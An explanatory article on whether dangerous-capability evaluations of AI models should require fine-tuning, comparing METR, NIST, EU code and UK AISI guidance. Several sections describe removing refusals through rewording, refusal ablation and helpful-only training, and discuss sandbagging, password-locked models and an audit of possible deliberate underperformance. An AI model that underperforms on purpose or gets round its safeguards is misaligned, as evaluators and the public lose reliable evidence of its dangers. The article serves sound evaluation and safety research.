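# Should capability elicitation protocols require fine-tuning, or is prompting enough?

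## What capability elicitation is and where fine-tuning comes in

Capability elicitation is the work of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to perform as well as it can on a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. The term is used in AI evaluation, where companies, independent researchers and governments examine new models, often before release. One of their main concerns is whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon.

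Elicitation is necessary because nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its code. Engineers train a model on very large amounts of data instead of writing its instructions by hand, so they have to test it to find out what it has learned. The results depend a good deal on how they test it. A model may fail a programming problem when a tester types in a single question, but solve it if it can run its code and correct its mistakes. Under-elicitation is when testers underestimate a model's abilities because they did too little to bring them out.

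Evaluators can improve only the prompts and tools, which leaves the model unchanged, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the kind of task in the test. Fine-tuning takes data, time and a degree of access to the model that outsiders often lack. Whether published testing protocols should still require it matters in practice because companies and governments use the results to decide what to release.

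### From a test to a release decision

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps for assessing the risk that a model lets a person without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators cannot stage that attack, so the paper proposes capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Evaluators also need to know how people of different skill levels do on the same exercises with only internet search, since a model's score means little without that comparison. They then test the model, and if it cannot lift the non-expert to the next tier up, a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer has grounds to argue that this route to harm adds no unacceptable risk.

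Developers run such tests on their own models. Independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also run them. In the United States, the work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the Center asked for comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026. NAAIMES (2026), an international network, has since built on that guide with advice for third-party evaluators, including on elicitation.

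The developer then compares the result with a rule it wrote beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules as if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a biological or chemical weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. According to the report, Amazon's framework rules out public deployment of models above its thresholds without suitable mitigations. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

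An evaluator who elicits too little can therefore cause real harm without noticing. A dangerous model scores below the threshold, so the condition for stronger safeguards isn't met, and the developer releases it with light protection. An inflated score is also harmful, because it delays or restricts a useful product.

### What evaluators can change

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Developers first set the weights by pre-training the model on a very large amount of text and other data, then adjust them in a shorter stage called post-training.

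Prompting, in the broad sense used here, covers every kind of elicitation that leaves the model's weights unchanged. All the techniques in UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* are of this kind: prompts that encourage the model to break a problem into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. Much of this relies on scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation brought gains comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

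Better scaffolding can greatly raise a model's score without changing its weights. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory-handling flaws in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. A later team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. The case shows that weak testing can understate a model's capabilities, and it is evidence against the view that only fine-tuning can reveal them.

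Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, in one of two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers show the model example problems with good answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Supervised fine-tuning requires a person or system that can produce good answers, whereas reinforcement learning only requires one that can recognise them.

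Evaluators use these methods for different purposes, and much of the confusion about "requiring fine-tuning" comes from mixing up those purposes. Basic fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools reliably, without teaching the task in the test. A model fresh from pre-training mostly continues whatever text it receives, so without some such training an evaluator would be measuring how well it follows instructions more than how well it can do the task. Models sold as assistants have normally had this training already.

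Refusals are a separate problem. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, so a model's refusal to write an exploit doesn't show whether it could write one. In its example elicitation guidelines, METR classifies ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, meaning they are unrelated to underlying ability and a small amount of training is likely to fix them. The usual remedy is a helpful-only model, a version trained to assist without refusing.

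Task fine-tuning goes further by training the model on the kind of task under test, using examples or rewards. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats it as the main alternative to prompting a helpful-only model. The evaluator trains the model on one set of tasks and tests it on another, because otherwise a high score could reflect memory instead of skill. For the same reason, METR advises against any training on solutions to the test tasks.

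The objection that task fine-tuning creates an ability instead of measuring one matters less for a risk assessment than it seems to. If an attacker could add a missing skill with a modest set of examples, its absence at release would not protect the victims. The risk depends on whether an attacker could add the skill and what resources that would take.

### Showing that a model can, and showing that it cannot

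Let S(m) be the score a model reaches under elicitation method m, and let T be the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. To show that the model can do the task, an evaluator needs only one method for which S(m) ≥ T. Even a prompt found by luck is enough, provided that the success is genuine and the model did not have the answer from its training data. The evaluator doesn't need a large sample either. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) treats a large sample as a requirement only for estimating average performance.

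To show that the model cannot do it, the evaluator needs S(m) < T for every method that counts, including methods nobody on the team has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to test whether elicitation has reached its limit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this "a commonplace of AI evaluation".

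Yet developers often make negative claims. Goemans and colleagues define an inability claim as one that a system is not capable of some harmful act "even absent any safeguards". They distinguish it from control, where existing safeguards stop the system, and from trustworthiness, where the system could do harm but reliably does not. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers relied primarily on inability at the time. The standard inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) already includes fine-tuning. The developer argues that the system fails the proxy tasks even after being trained to do them, and would be safe even if published with every restriction removed.

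Evaluators can avoid this difficulty by bounding what a particular group of people could elicit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, where the worry is human misuse, evaluators need only consider what humans can elicit, not everything latent in the model, provided the evaluators are better at elicitation than the attackers. Redwood Research calls this "human-bounding elicitation" and gives the example of a red team (a group that plays the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists they stand in for. No such team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which is in effect what a developer faces in the years after it publishes a model's weights.

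Put as an inequality, a sound inability claim needs

best score within the attacker's reach ≤ best score the evaluators found + safety margin < T

where the safety margin is an allowance for ability that the testing may have missed. Evaluators observe only the middle term. Everything else rests on argument about what attackers can do and how much the evaluators left undone, and the dispute over fine-tuning is about those two things.

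### Five premises

The case for a requirement can be laid out so that each part is open to separate attack.

1. The evaluation must bound what relevant actors could obtain from the model.
2. Prompting alone falls materially short of that.
3. Fine-tuning gives a more trustworthy bound.
4. Relevant actors can fine-tune the model, or can reach the same result some other way.
5. Evaluators can fine-tune at proportionate cost, with access that they can realistically obtain.

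If all five premises hold, testing rules should require task fine-tuning wherever a developer bases its decision on a claim that the model cannot do something. If a premise fails, the consequence depends on which one. If prompting already brings out nearly all of a model's capability, the requirement adds little. If the relevant actors cannot fine-tune the model or match the results of fine-tuning, a fine-tuned score overstates the danger they pose. But if evaluators merely lack the access or the money to fine-tune, the danger remains, and the rule-maker has to find a substitute, perhaps a wider safety margin. The claim that fine-tuning gives a more trustworthy bound also needs support beyond the claim that it raises scores, since a higher score may still be well below the model's true capability.

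### Why the test should be about the attacker

Premise 1 is the least technical of the five, and the rest depend on it. A developer who says a model cannot help a criminal write malware is also making a claim about the criminal, who will not give up after one failed prompt. METR defends the premise on this ground in its guidelines. People in the threat model may modify the model themselves if the developer publishes the weights, a thief takes them, or an employee has access to them. Even if the weights are secure, a popular model will have users who try many different approaches, and it is hard to predict what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. METR also notes that an outside evaluator may suspect a company of adjusting its model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of the ability, which active elicitation makes harder to get away with. METR describes its detailed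 recommendations as informed guesses, but these reasons depend on who has access and who has an incentive to cheat, and they do not need an experiment to support them.

The premise does not by itself call for fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues argue that limited effort may suffice where the threat actor is unsophisticated, and that only more capable actors call for state-of-the-art elicitation, which typically includes fine-tuning. In its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST similarly advises evaluators to allow for any gap between their own effort and what a threat actor could apply. Some capable actors may not be relevant. Barnett and Thiergart note that a well-resourced state might find it easier to pursue its aims directly than to get help from a model no better than its own staff, though they do not expect this to hold once models exceed human ability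 or make attacks cheap to automate.

The main objection to requiring fine-tuning is that many evaluations aren't meant to find the upper limit of a model's capabilities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a range of legitimate aims, including tracking progress, comparing systems and understanding patterns of behaviour. A hospital choosing between two transcription tools wants to know how often each one errs in ordinary use, and testing a version that a red team had spent a month training wouldn't help. The objection also applies to safety testing, because the public will use a product with refusals, filters and monitoring, and a regulator might reasonably ask what that product does. NIST's draft suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished system, and a developer may rely entirely on the safeguards to argue that its product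 is safe.

A test of the product as shipped can support a claim about safeguards, but not a claim that the model lacks the ability. It also stops being informative once someone steals the weights or finds a way around the refusals. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. A shipped product can also include more than prompting, since some developers sell a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train the model on their own data without seeing its weights.

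Advocates of requiring fine-tuning have more reason to worry about a further limit. Once a developer concedes that a model may be dangerous and protects it accordingly, proving the danger by fine-tuning changes little. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would lose their central place as models crossed successive dangerous thresholds, and the precautionary releases of 2025 fit that prediction. Most frameworks, however, have more than one threshold. In the version that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level above "High" and requires further development to halt there until safeguards meet a stricter standard. A company that concedes a model is "High" but denies that it is "Critical" is making another inability argument, about a more dangerous ability.

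## What the published guidance asks for

The guidance from METR and NIST and the European Union's code of practice all mention fine-tuning, but an evaluator can fully comply with any of them and, in some cases, never train the model on the kind of task under test. How much fine-tuning an evaluator must do depends on phrases like "at least", "such as" and "or other means", and on the document's standing. Strong wording in a non-binding draft may matter less than a mild example in a code that companies use to show they are obeying the law.

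### Who issued the guidance and what force it has

METR wrote its elicitation guidelines in March 2024 for AI developers and outside evaluators. METR's *Resources* page, which collects them, is version 0.1 and describes the accompanying evaluation protocol as a "beta" and an early working draft. METR wrote the guidelines with autonomous abilities in mind, meaning a model's capacity to carry out long tasks on its own, but suggested in the protocol that they could help with any evaluation that depends on what a model can do (METR, 2024).

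NIST released the second draft of its misuse guidelines, AI 800-1, on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The guidelines are voluntary, and NIST wrote them mainly for the companies that first develop a model. NIST defines a "practice" as a suggestion and warns that its recommendations may not suit every case. An organisation that prefers another method can document why that method works at least as well. The draft was based partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked five days after the release. NIST's page on the guidelines still shows the second draft and no final version.

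NIST issued a newer text, AI 800-2, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. It covers choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks for language models and agents, so it does not replace the misuse guidelines. It is also voluntary and is meant for technical staff who run such benchmarks. NIST expects to write more guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

The EU's code has more official backing. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that a company can use the code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic,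 Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed that chapter alone. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have all released open-weight models, are not listed as signatories.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them by methods that reflect the state of the art, whether or not they have signed the code. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce such duties, including by fines, on 2 August 2026, but the code itself did not become law. A provider that tests carelessly risks a penalty for breaching the Act, and its record under the code would be part of the evidence. However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that adherence to it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

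In its post on elicitation, UK AISI describes how its research teams work and encourages others to adopt the same practices. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), is a guide for third-party evaluators. According to UK AISI, it is the first best-practice document the network has completed. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a notice of the guide, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), dated 24 July.

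| Document | Date | Status | Main addressee | Task fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, elicitation guidelines | March 2024 | Voluntary; version 0.1 | Developers and evaluators | Recommended, with better scaffolding as the alternative; basic fine-tuning is a minimum |
| NIST, AI 800-1 | January 2025 | Voluntary; second public draft | Initial developers of foundation models | Recommended, as one of several means |
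| European Commission, code of practice | July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with binding law | Providers of models with systemic risk | Given as an example; arguably required where the relevant misuse actors can do it |
| UK AISI, elicitation post | 2025 | Account of in-house practice | Its own researchers, and others who test models | Not in its list of techniques |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, best-practice guide | July 2026 | Voluntary | Third-party evaluators | Not mentioned in its section on elicitation |

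### METR's procedure for sorting failures

Of these texts, METR's comes closest to a step-by-step procedure. It is meant to help evaluators estimate what a moderate amount of further elicitation would achieve without doing all of that work. They need a development set of tasks to practise on and a test set for the final score.

Elicitation starts with a minimum: "Perform at least basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, and general agency." Agency here means roughly the tendency to pursue a goal through many steps. The evaluator also provides the best scaffolding available. At the very least, it must let the model reason in writing before acting, use a command line and see the results, and handle tasks that exceed the amount of text it can process at once. If there are several trained versions or scaffolds, the evaluator uses the highest-scoring combination. METR adds that elicitation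 is not yet sufficient if a new model follows instructions or uses tools noticeably worse than its predecessors did.

The evaluator then runs the model on the development set, reads through its attempts and sorts the failures into three types.

METR classes ethical refusals as spurious failures, which a small fix would remove on nearly every task. Other examples are a bug that cuts off the task instructions and an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or cannot use something it read earlier. Tradeoffs are failures that are easy to correct on one task, but the correction may hurt performance on others. For instance, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but hurt on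 one that needs care.

Everything else depends on separating spurious failures from real ones, so METR gives tests for telling them apart. An attentive person without expert knowledge should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and the same mistake should recur, mostly in the same direction. Training can remove a model's consistent tendency to underestimate how hard tasks are, but if the model overestimates some tasks and underestimates others, its judgement is poor, and METR counts that as a real failure.

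Under METR's guidance, evaluators may train the model on the kind of task under test when they try to fix failures on the development set. They must fix all spurious failures. For tradeoffs and real failures, METR tells them to either train the model or improve the scaffolding, whichever they choose. They may stop after addressing every major type of failure, or the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing.

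Finally, the evaluator runs the test set. If a failure is spurious, the evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the error and let the model continue from that point, or count the attempt as a success. Real failures still count as failures. Tradeoffs can be treated as either real or spurious failures, depending on what the evaluator decided during development.

In an invented example, a model solves 8 of 20 test tasks, for a raw score of 40%. Of its 12 failures, 5 are spurious, 3 are tradeoffs and 4 are real. If the evaluator counts the spurious failures as successes, the score rises to 65%, and if the tradeoffs count as well, it rises to 80%. With a danger threshold of 60%, the raw score would support an inability claim, but either adjusted score would contradict it. But if two of the five failures classed as spurious were really limits of the model, the adjusted score without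 the tradeoffs would be 55%, below the threshold.

Counting a failure as a success deliberately errs toward overestimating the model's ability, since the model might have failed later in the same task for another reason. But it lets evaluators who cannot train the model account for what a little training would do.

METR's guidance includes several checks on the evaluator's discretion. A third party can read the test transcripts and confirm that each remaining failure has an explanation that fits the rules. Discarding or repeating runs must not lower the total score, since a drop suggests that someone is gaming the test. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has tuned the model too closely to the development tasks. METR also advises trying the whole procedure on a reference model, such as a password-locked model, which is trained to hide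 an ability unless the prompt contains a password. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation by this method, and no experiment had confirmed that the three types of failure are distinct in the way it supposes. It therefore offered its recommendations only as informed guesses. METR also says the method may understate a model's ability if some fixable weakness never shows up as a recognisable failure, and overstate it if the evaluator wrongly classes real failures as spurious. It promised to number later versions explicitly. The bibliography of the 2026 network guide still lists the 2024 protocol, alongside a 2025 METR page on best practices for running agent evaluations.

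### A goal with the means left open

In Practice 4.1 of its misuse draft, NIST tells evaluators to "Maximize model performance on evaluation tasks" by adjusting prompts, scaffolding, "fine-tuning the model, or other means". The "or" makes fine-tuning one option among several. Taken strictly, though, "maximize" would require fine-tuning whenever it would raise the score further than prompting alone.

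The next recommendation, to allow for any gap between the evaluators' effort and a threat actor's resources, makes this less demanding. Evaluators who could not fine-tune may still report the result, provided they take into account what an attacker might add when they interpret it. NIST gives no figure or method for that allowance, so two careful evaluators could interpret the same score quite differently.

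Earlier in the same list, NIST suggests that developers consider starting with automated or otherwise cheaper tests to indicate that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, then moving on to more precise and costly ones if the results are unclear or worrying. This is a sensible way to save money, but if the cheap test uses poor prompts and the model fails it, developers have no reason to run the better test and may miss a dangerous capability. The recommendation to maximise performance applies to both stages, and the sequence works only if developers follow it in the first.

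NIST's definition of a dual-use foundation model supports the case for fine-tuning more strongly than Practice 4.1 does. The draft defines it as a model that shows high performance at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. A developer therefore cannot show that a model falls outside the guidelines by testing only the unmodified version.

Signatories to the EU code "will ensure" that evaluations use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The code lists fine-tuning after the words "such as", along with prompt engineering, scaffolding, tools and extra computation at run time, so that sentence does not require signatories to use every technique.

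A separate sentence commits signatories to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and to match the tools and scaffolding that the model will have in expected use. This minimum therefore does not require fine-tuning if the relevant misuse actors could only type prompts into a chat window. But if they could download the weights and train on them, a signatory would find it hard to justify relying on prompting alone.

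A signatory could argue that matching an attacker's elicitation capability means reaching the same result, whichever method produces it. The code's introductory recitals give that argument some support, since they welcome alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety and allow a method below the state of the art where it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. But the signatory would have to show that the best prompting elicits the capabilities that fine-tuning would, which is the empirical question behind the dispute over whether to require fine-tuning.

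The code also requires a signatory to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the European Commission's text lists under-elicitation among the uncertainties the margin must cover. Before a release, the signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report that describes how it elicited the model and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". A company that chose not to fine-tune would have to justify describing its model as "fully elicited" to the AI Office, whose questions now have legal force.

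These rules apply to the full assessment before release. During development, signatories also run lighter evaluations at points they choose in advance, and those do not have to meet the code's elicitation standard.

### Guidance that leaves fine-tuning out

In the network's guide, by contrast, the section on elicitation doesn't mention fine-tuning. The evaluator improves prompts by hand or with the help of another model, adjusts settings such as how long the model reasons, and records every change. To avoid overstating the model's performance, the evaluator splits the test questions into three sets: a handful to explore with, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. A careful evaluator would take the same precaution when fine-tuning.

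The guide omits fine-tuning without judging it unnecessary. It covers existing automated question-and-answer tests, run by evaluators who are often short of money and staff. It leaves out agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, as well as red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps human users. Tests for dangerous abilities often take one of those forms. For agentic tests, the guide refers readers to other documents, including METR's 2024 protocol, which sets basic fine-tuning as a minimum. According to UK AISI, the network also considers it an open question what evaluators with limited resources should prioritize, including in elicitation.

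Under the guide's definition, elicitation also "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound of capabilities", and evaluators should bring out ability to the level relevant to what they are measuring. NIST's AI 800-2 calls this "performance optimisation". A score from a test of ordinary performance is not enough to show that a model is unable to do something.

UK AISI's post does not list fine-tuning among its techniques, although its subject is closer to METR's. It opens with the need to test models "at the upper limit of their abilities", in risk areas that include cyber attacks and criminal misuse. The post summarises a longer checklist for the institute's researchers, so its short list of examples is weak evidence of what they actually do. UK AISI ties the amount of elicitation to the type of attacker. It notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge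 and access to computing power, and it uses elicitation experiments to see what each type could get out of a model. This approach is close to the EU code's minimum, but it is not mandatory.

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an independent checklist on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the techniques more openly than any of the official texts. It recommends that evaluators read the transcripts, find out how common spurious failures are and fix them. It then lists further training on similar tasks as a "Bonus". Like METR in practice, it treats task fine-tuning as an optional step for thorough evaluators.

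### Refusals and helpful-only models

The guidance documents agree more closely about refusals. None of them treats a refusal as evidence of inability, but they differ on who has to supply a remedy. METR classes ethical refusals as spurious failures, which the evaluator must fix or count as successes. NIST asks for less, saying that developers should "consider" testing the model without safeguards as well as with them.

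Under the EU code, the company that holds the model must give evaluation teams "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". A signatory that has made a helpful-only version must be ready to share it, but this provision doesn't require a signatory to make one. A company without one would still have to meet the elicitation standard some other way, and removing the refusals itself might well be the easiest. The code also provides for engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower a score.

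The international network asks the least of evaluators on this point. They should document whether the model's safeguards were on or off, justify that choice by the purpose of the test, and record any jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) they tried. An evaluator may therefore leave the safeguards on, as long as the report says so and justifies it. Anyone using the score to support an inability claim would have to notice that disclosure and discount the result.

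The independent checklist recommends that developers, at a minimum, give outside evaluators a helpful-only model and remove runtime safeguards such as output filters.

### Access to the weights

An evaluator who cannot train the model cannot follow an instruction to fine-tune it. METR improved its own agents in experiments and concluded that others could probably do significantly better, "especially with access to model weights or a more flexible finetuning API". Its guidelines do not require weight access for testing, and evaluators need it less because they have the option of counting spurious failures as successes.

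NIST discusses access mainly under a different heading, safeguard testing. It says a red team should consider every level of access a threat actor might have, from a limited interface to the code and parameters, and find the lowest level at which an attack succeeds. It adds that a developer can give the red team more access than an attacker would have, to make up for the attacker's advantage in time or expertise.

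The EU code lists model activations (the network's internal signals) and gradients (the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights) among the things a team may need "as appropriate". It does not list possession of the weights. But it requires access to be adequate for conducting evaluations under the same appendix, which includes the elicitation standard and its minimum. If the relevant misuse actor can fine-tune, access that rules out fine-tuning is hard to call adequate. The wording supports this reading but leaves room for a narrower one. Signatories must also weigh the risk that deeper access poses to the model's security.

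The code entitles outside evaluators to the same adequate access. Signatories must appoint some unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. If the search fails, the signatory must take the missing evaluation into account as an additional uncertainty. Who counts as qualified was still under discussion in the summer of 2026. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, the AI Office asked experts what independence and qualifications such evaluators should have.

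After release, independent evaluators also get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest mitigations. The provider may offer this through an interface, on its own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights, "as appropriate". An interface that only accepts prompts would seem to satisfy this rule, so the rule is weaker on this point than the one for tests before release.

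### Developers' own frameworks

Companies also write their own frameworks, which may be stricter or looser than this guidance. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, internal teams usually assess capabilities first and then mitigations. Third-party assessments can support either stage "where appropriate", a much weaker requirement than the EU code's general duty to appoint outside evaluators. For companies that have signed the code, this difference matters mostly outside Europe, because within Europe they must keep a framework that is at least state of the art and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The code's elicitation minimum also applies there, whatever the framework says about fine-tuning. A framework need only describe the company's methods at a high level, so the details showing whether the company fine-tuned a particular model go into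 the report on that model. Companies that have not signed can set stricter or looser rules, but in Europe they must persuade the AI Office by other means that their testing meets the Act.

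## Helpful-only models and the removal of refusals

Evaluators have to deal with refusals first, whatever their company's framework says about fine-tuning. Training a model to refuse changes its answers but leaves intact most of the knowledge of chemistry or software it learned in pre-training.

Two models can refuse equally often but differ greatly in what they could do. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a proof-of-concept study, rated several 2024 models on dangerous knowledge and willingness to comply. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both strongly tended to refuse, but o1 had a high level of dangerous knowledge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had little. A tester who looked only at refusals would have rated them alike, although o1 would be more dangerous if someone stole its weights. The study argues that companies should report results from tests run before and after they add safeguards.

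### How refusals lower a score

Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, refuses 30 and solves 42 of the 70 it attempts. Graders normally mark refusals as failures, so the model scores 42%. If it succeeded on the refused tasks at the same 60% rate as on those it attempted, it would solve another 18 and score 60%. With a danger threshold of 55%, evaluators using the reported score would conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability, even though its corrected score is above the threshold.

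The correction depends on an assumption. Let r be the share of tasks the model refuses, p its success rate on the tasks it attempts, and q the success rate it would have had on the tasks it refused. Then

reported score = (1 − r)p

score without refusals = (1 − r)p + rq

Evaluators can observe r and p but not q. The 60% figure assumes that q equals p, as does an evaluator who drops the refused tasks and reports the score on the rest. Models tend to refuse the most openly dangerous requests, which may also be the hardest. If q were only 30%, the score without refusals would be 51%, still below the threshold. But some of the refused tasks may be easy but alarmingly worded, and if q were 80%, the score would be 66%. The model crosses the threshold if it can solve at least 13 of the 30 tasks it refused, and evaluators can only find out whether it can by getting it to try them.

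Refusals matter more in long tasks, because an agent may stop at any step. An agent with a 5% chance of refusing at each step will get through a 20-step task without refusing in only about 36% of attempts. Some refusals are also hard to recognise. METR lists several failures that resemble refusals, such as wrongly claiming to have no internet access, doing half the task and suggesting that someone else finish it, or only describing what the work would involve. An automatic grader may record all of these as lack of skill, so evaluators have to read the transcripts to estimate r.

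### Rewording the prompt

Evaluators with only ordinary access to a model can try to phrase their requests so that it complies. This takes little effort, and an attacker with the same access would do the same. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists "breaking safeguards" as an elicitation method, separate from prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

It is hard to predict which wording will avoid a refusal. Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI, found that models refused cybersecurity requests more often when the user said the work was authorised, for instance as part of a sanctioned training exercise. The researchers had expected the opposite. When they rewrote refused prompts to remove the claims of authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Models refused most often when a claim of authorisation appeared alongside words that suggest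 an attack.

Rewording helped, but more than half of the refusals remained. The same proportional cut would leave about 19 of the 30 refusals in the example above. If the model solved 60% of the tasks it then attempted, it would score about 49%, and the evaluator would still wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold. Heavy rewording can also change what the test measures, because removing every dangerous detail may leave a harmless task that is easier or harder for the model than the original.

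### A helpful-only version from the developer

A developer can avoid most of this by supplying a helpful-only model. It can keep a version from training that never received the safeguards, or train the refusals out of the finished model. Anthropic does the latter for some tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of its automated biology tests "are prone to refusal-based underperformance" on the ordinary model, so it runs them on a helpful-only one. It can generally run its tests of AI research skills on the ordinary model, which doesn't refuse them. Requiring helpful-only models for every test would therefore sometimes add work for no gain.

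To test a helpful-only model, an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation but not the model's weights or any training skill. However, the helpful-only model may follow instructions or use tools less well than the product, because the developer may have made it from an earlier stage of training or spent less effort on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes an audit of test transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance. The biology transcripts came from a helpful-only snapshot, the cyber transcripts from the final model and the AI research transcripts from a near-final one. An evaluator can check whether the helpful-only model is weaker by running it and the product on harmless tasks about as hard as the dangerous ones. If the helpful-only model does worse on the harmless tasks, its score on the dangerous ones is probably too low.

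Training a model to comply can also change its behaviour in unintended ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied how narrow training can make a model behave badly more generally. It reports that a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o already had a misalignment score of 7% before the researchers trained it further, apparently as a side effect of the helpful-only training. Further training on some datasets, including harmless ones written by people, raised the score to up to three times that level. The researchers did not know whether this was specific to the model. A higher misalignment score doesn't mean that the model is less able, but it makes it harder to treat a helpful-only model as the product with only its refusals removed.

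A helpful-only model also does not always put full effort into a task. In a sample of 780 transcripts from tests of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found four in which the helpful-only model reasoned at length about the trade-offs in its task and whether success was possible under a strict reading of the instructions. The task was to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic found no clear sign of deliberate sandbagging, though it used another of its own models to choose which transcripts people would review.

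### Light fine-tuning by the evaluator

Evaluators who can train the model can remove its refusals themselves, without waiting for the developer. They can fine-tune it on examples of compliance, or use refusal ablation, which finds and suppresses the pattern in the network's internal signals associated with refusing. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* packages both methods for open-weight models. It measures accuracy, compliance with harmful prompts, and the overall quality of the model's text, since a crude removal of refusals could damage the model and make it look less able than it is. In tests on Meta's Llama-3 models, larger models had more dangerous capability once their safeguards were removed, a trend that a test of refusals could miss entirely.

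Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requires access to its weights or a fine-tuning API, and a developer that offers an API may screen the training data for harmful content. If evaluators train the model on good answers to biology questions and its biology score rises, they can't tell whether the model has become more willing to answer or has learned some biology. Training on examples of compliance in unrelated subjects avoids this problem. Once the examples teach the tested skill, the evaluators are doing task fine-tuning, even if they only meant to remove refusals.

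Neither light fine-tuning nor using a helpful-only model removes safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous exchanges. Only the developer can switch those off, unless the evaluator runs the model on its own computers.

### How much safeguards change scores

In its cyber tests of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran the model with and without external classifiers that block activities such as writing software exploits.

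| Cyber test of Claude Opus 4.8 | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduces a known flaw from a description, on the first try | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Firefox 147: turns a browser crash into at least a partial exploit | 68.8% | 0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finds a flaw without hints and uses it to write outside permitted memory | 18.1% | 4.9% |

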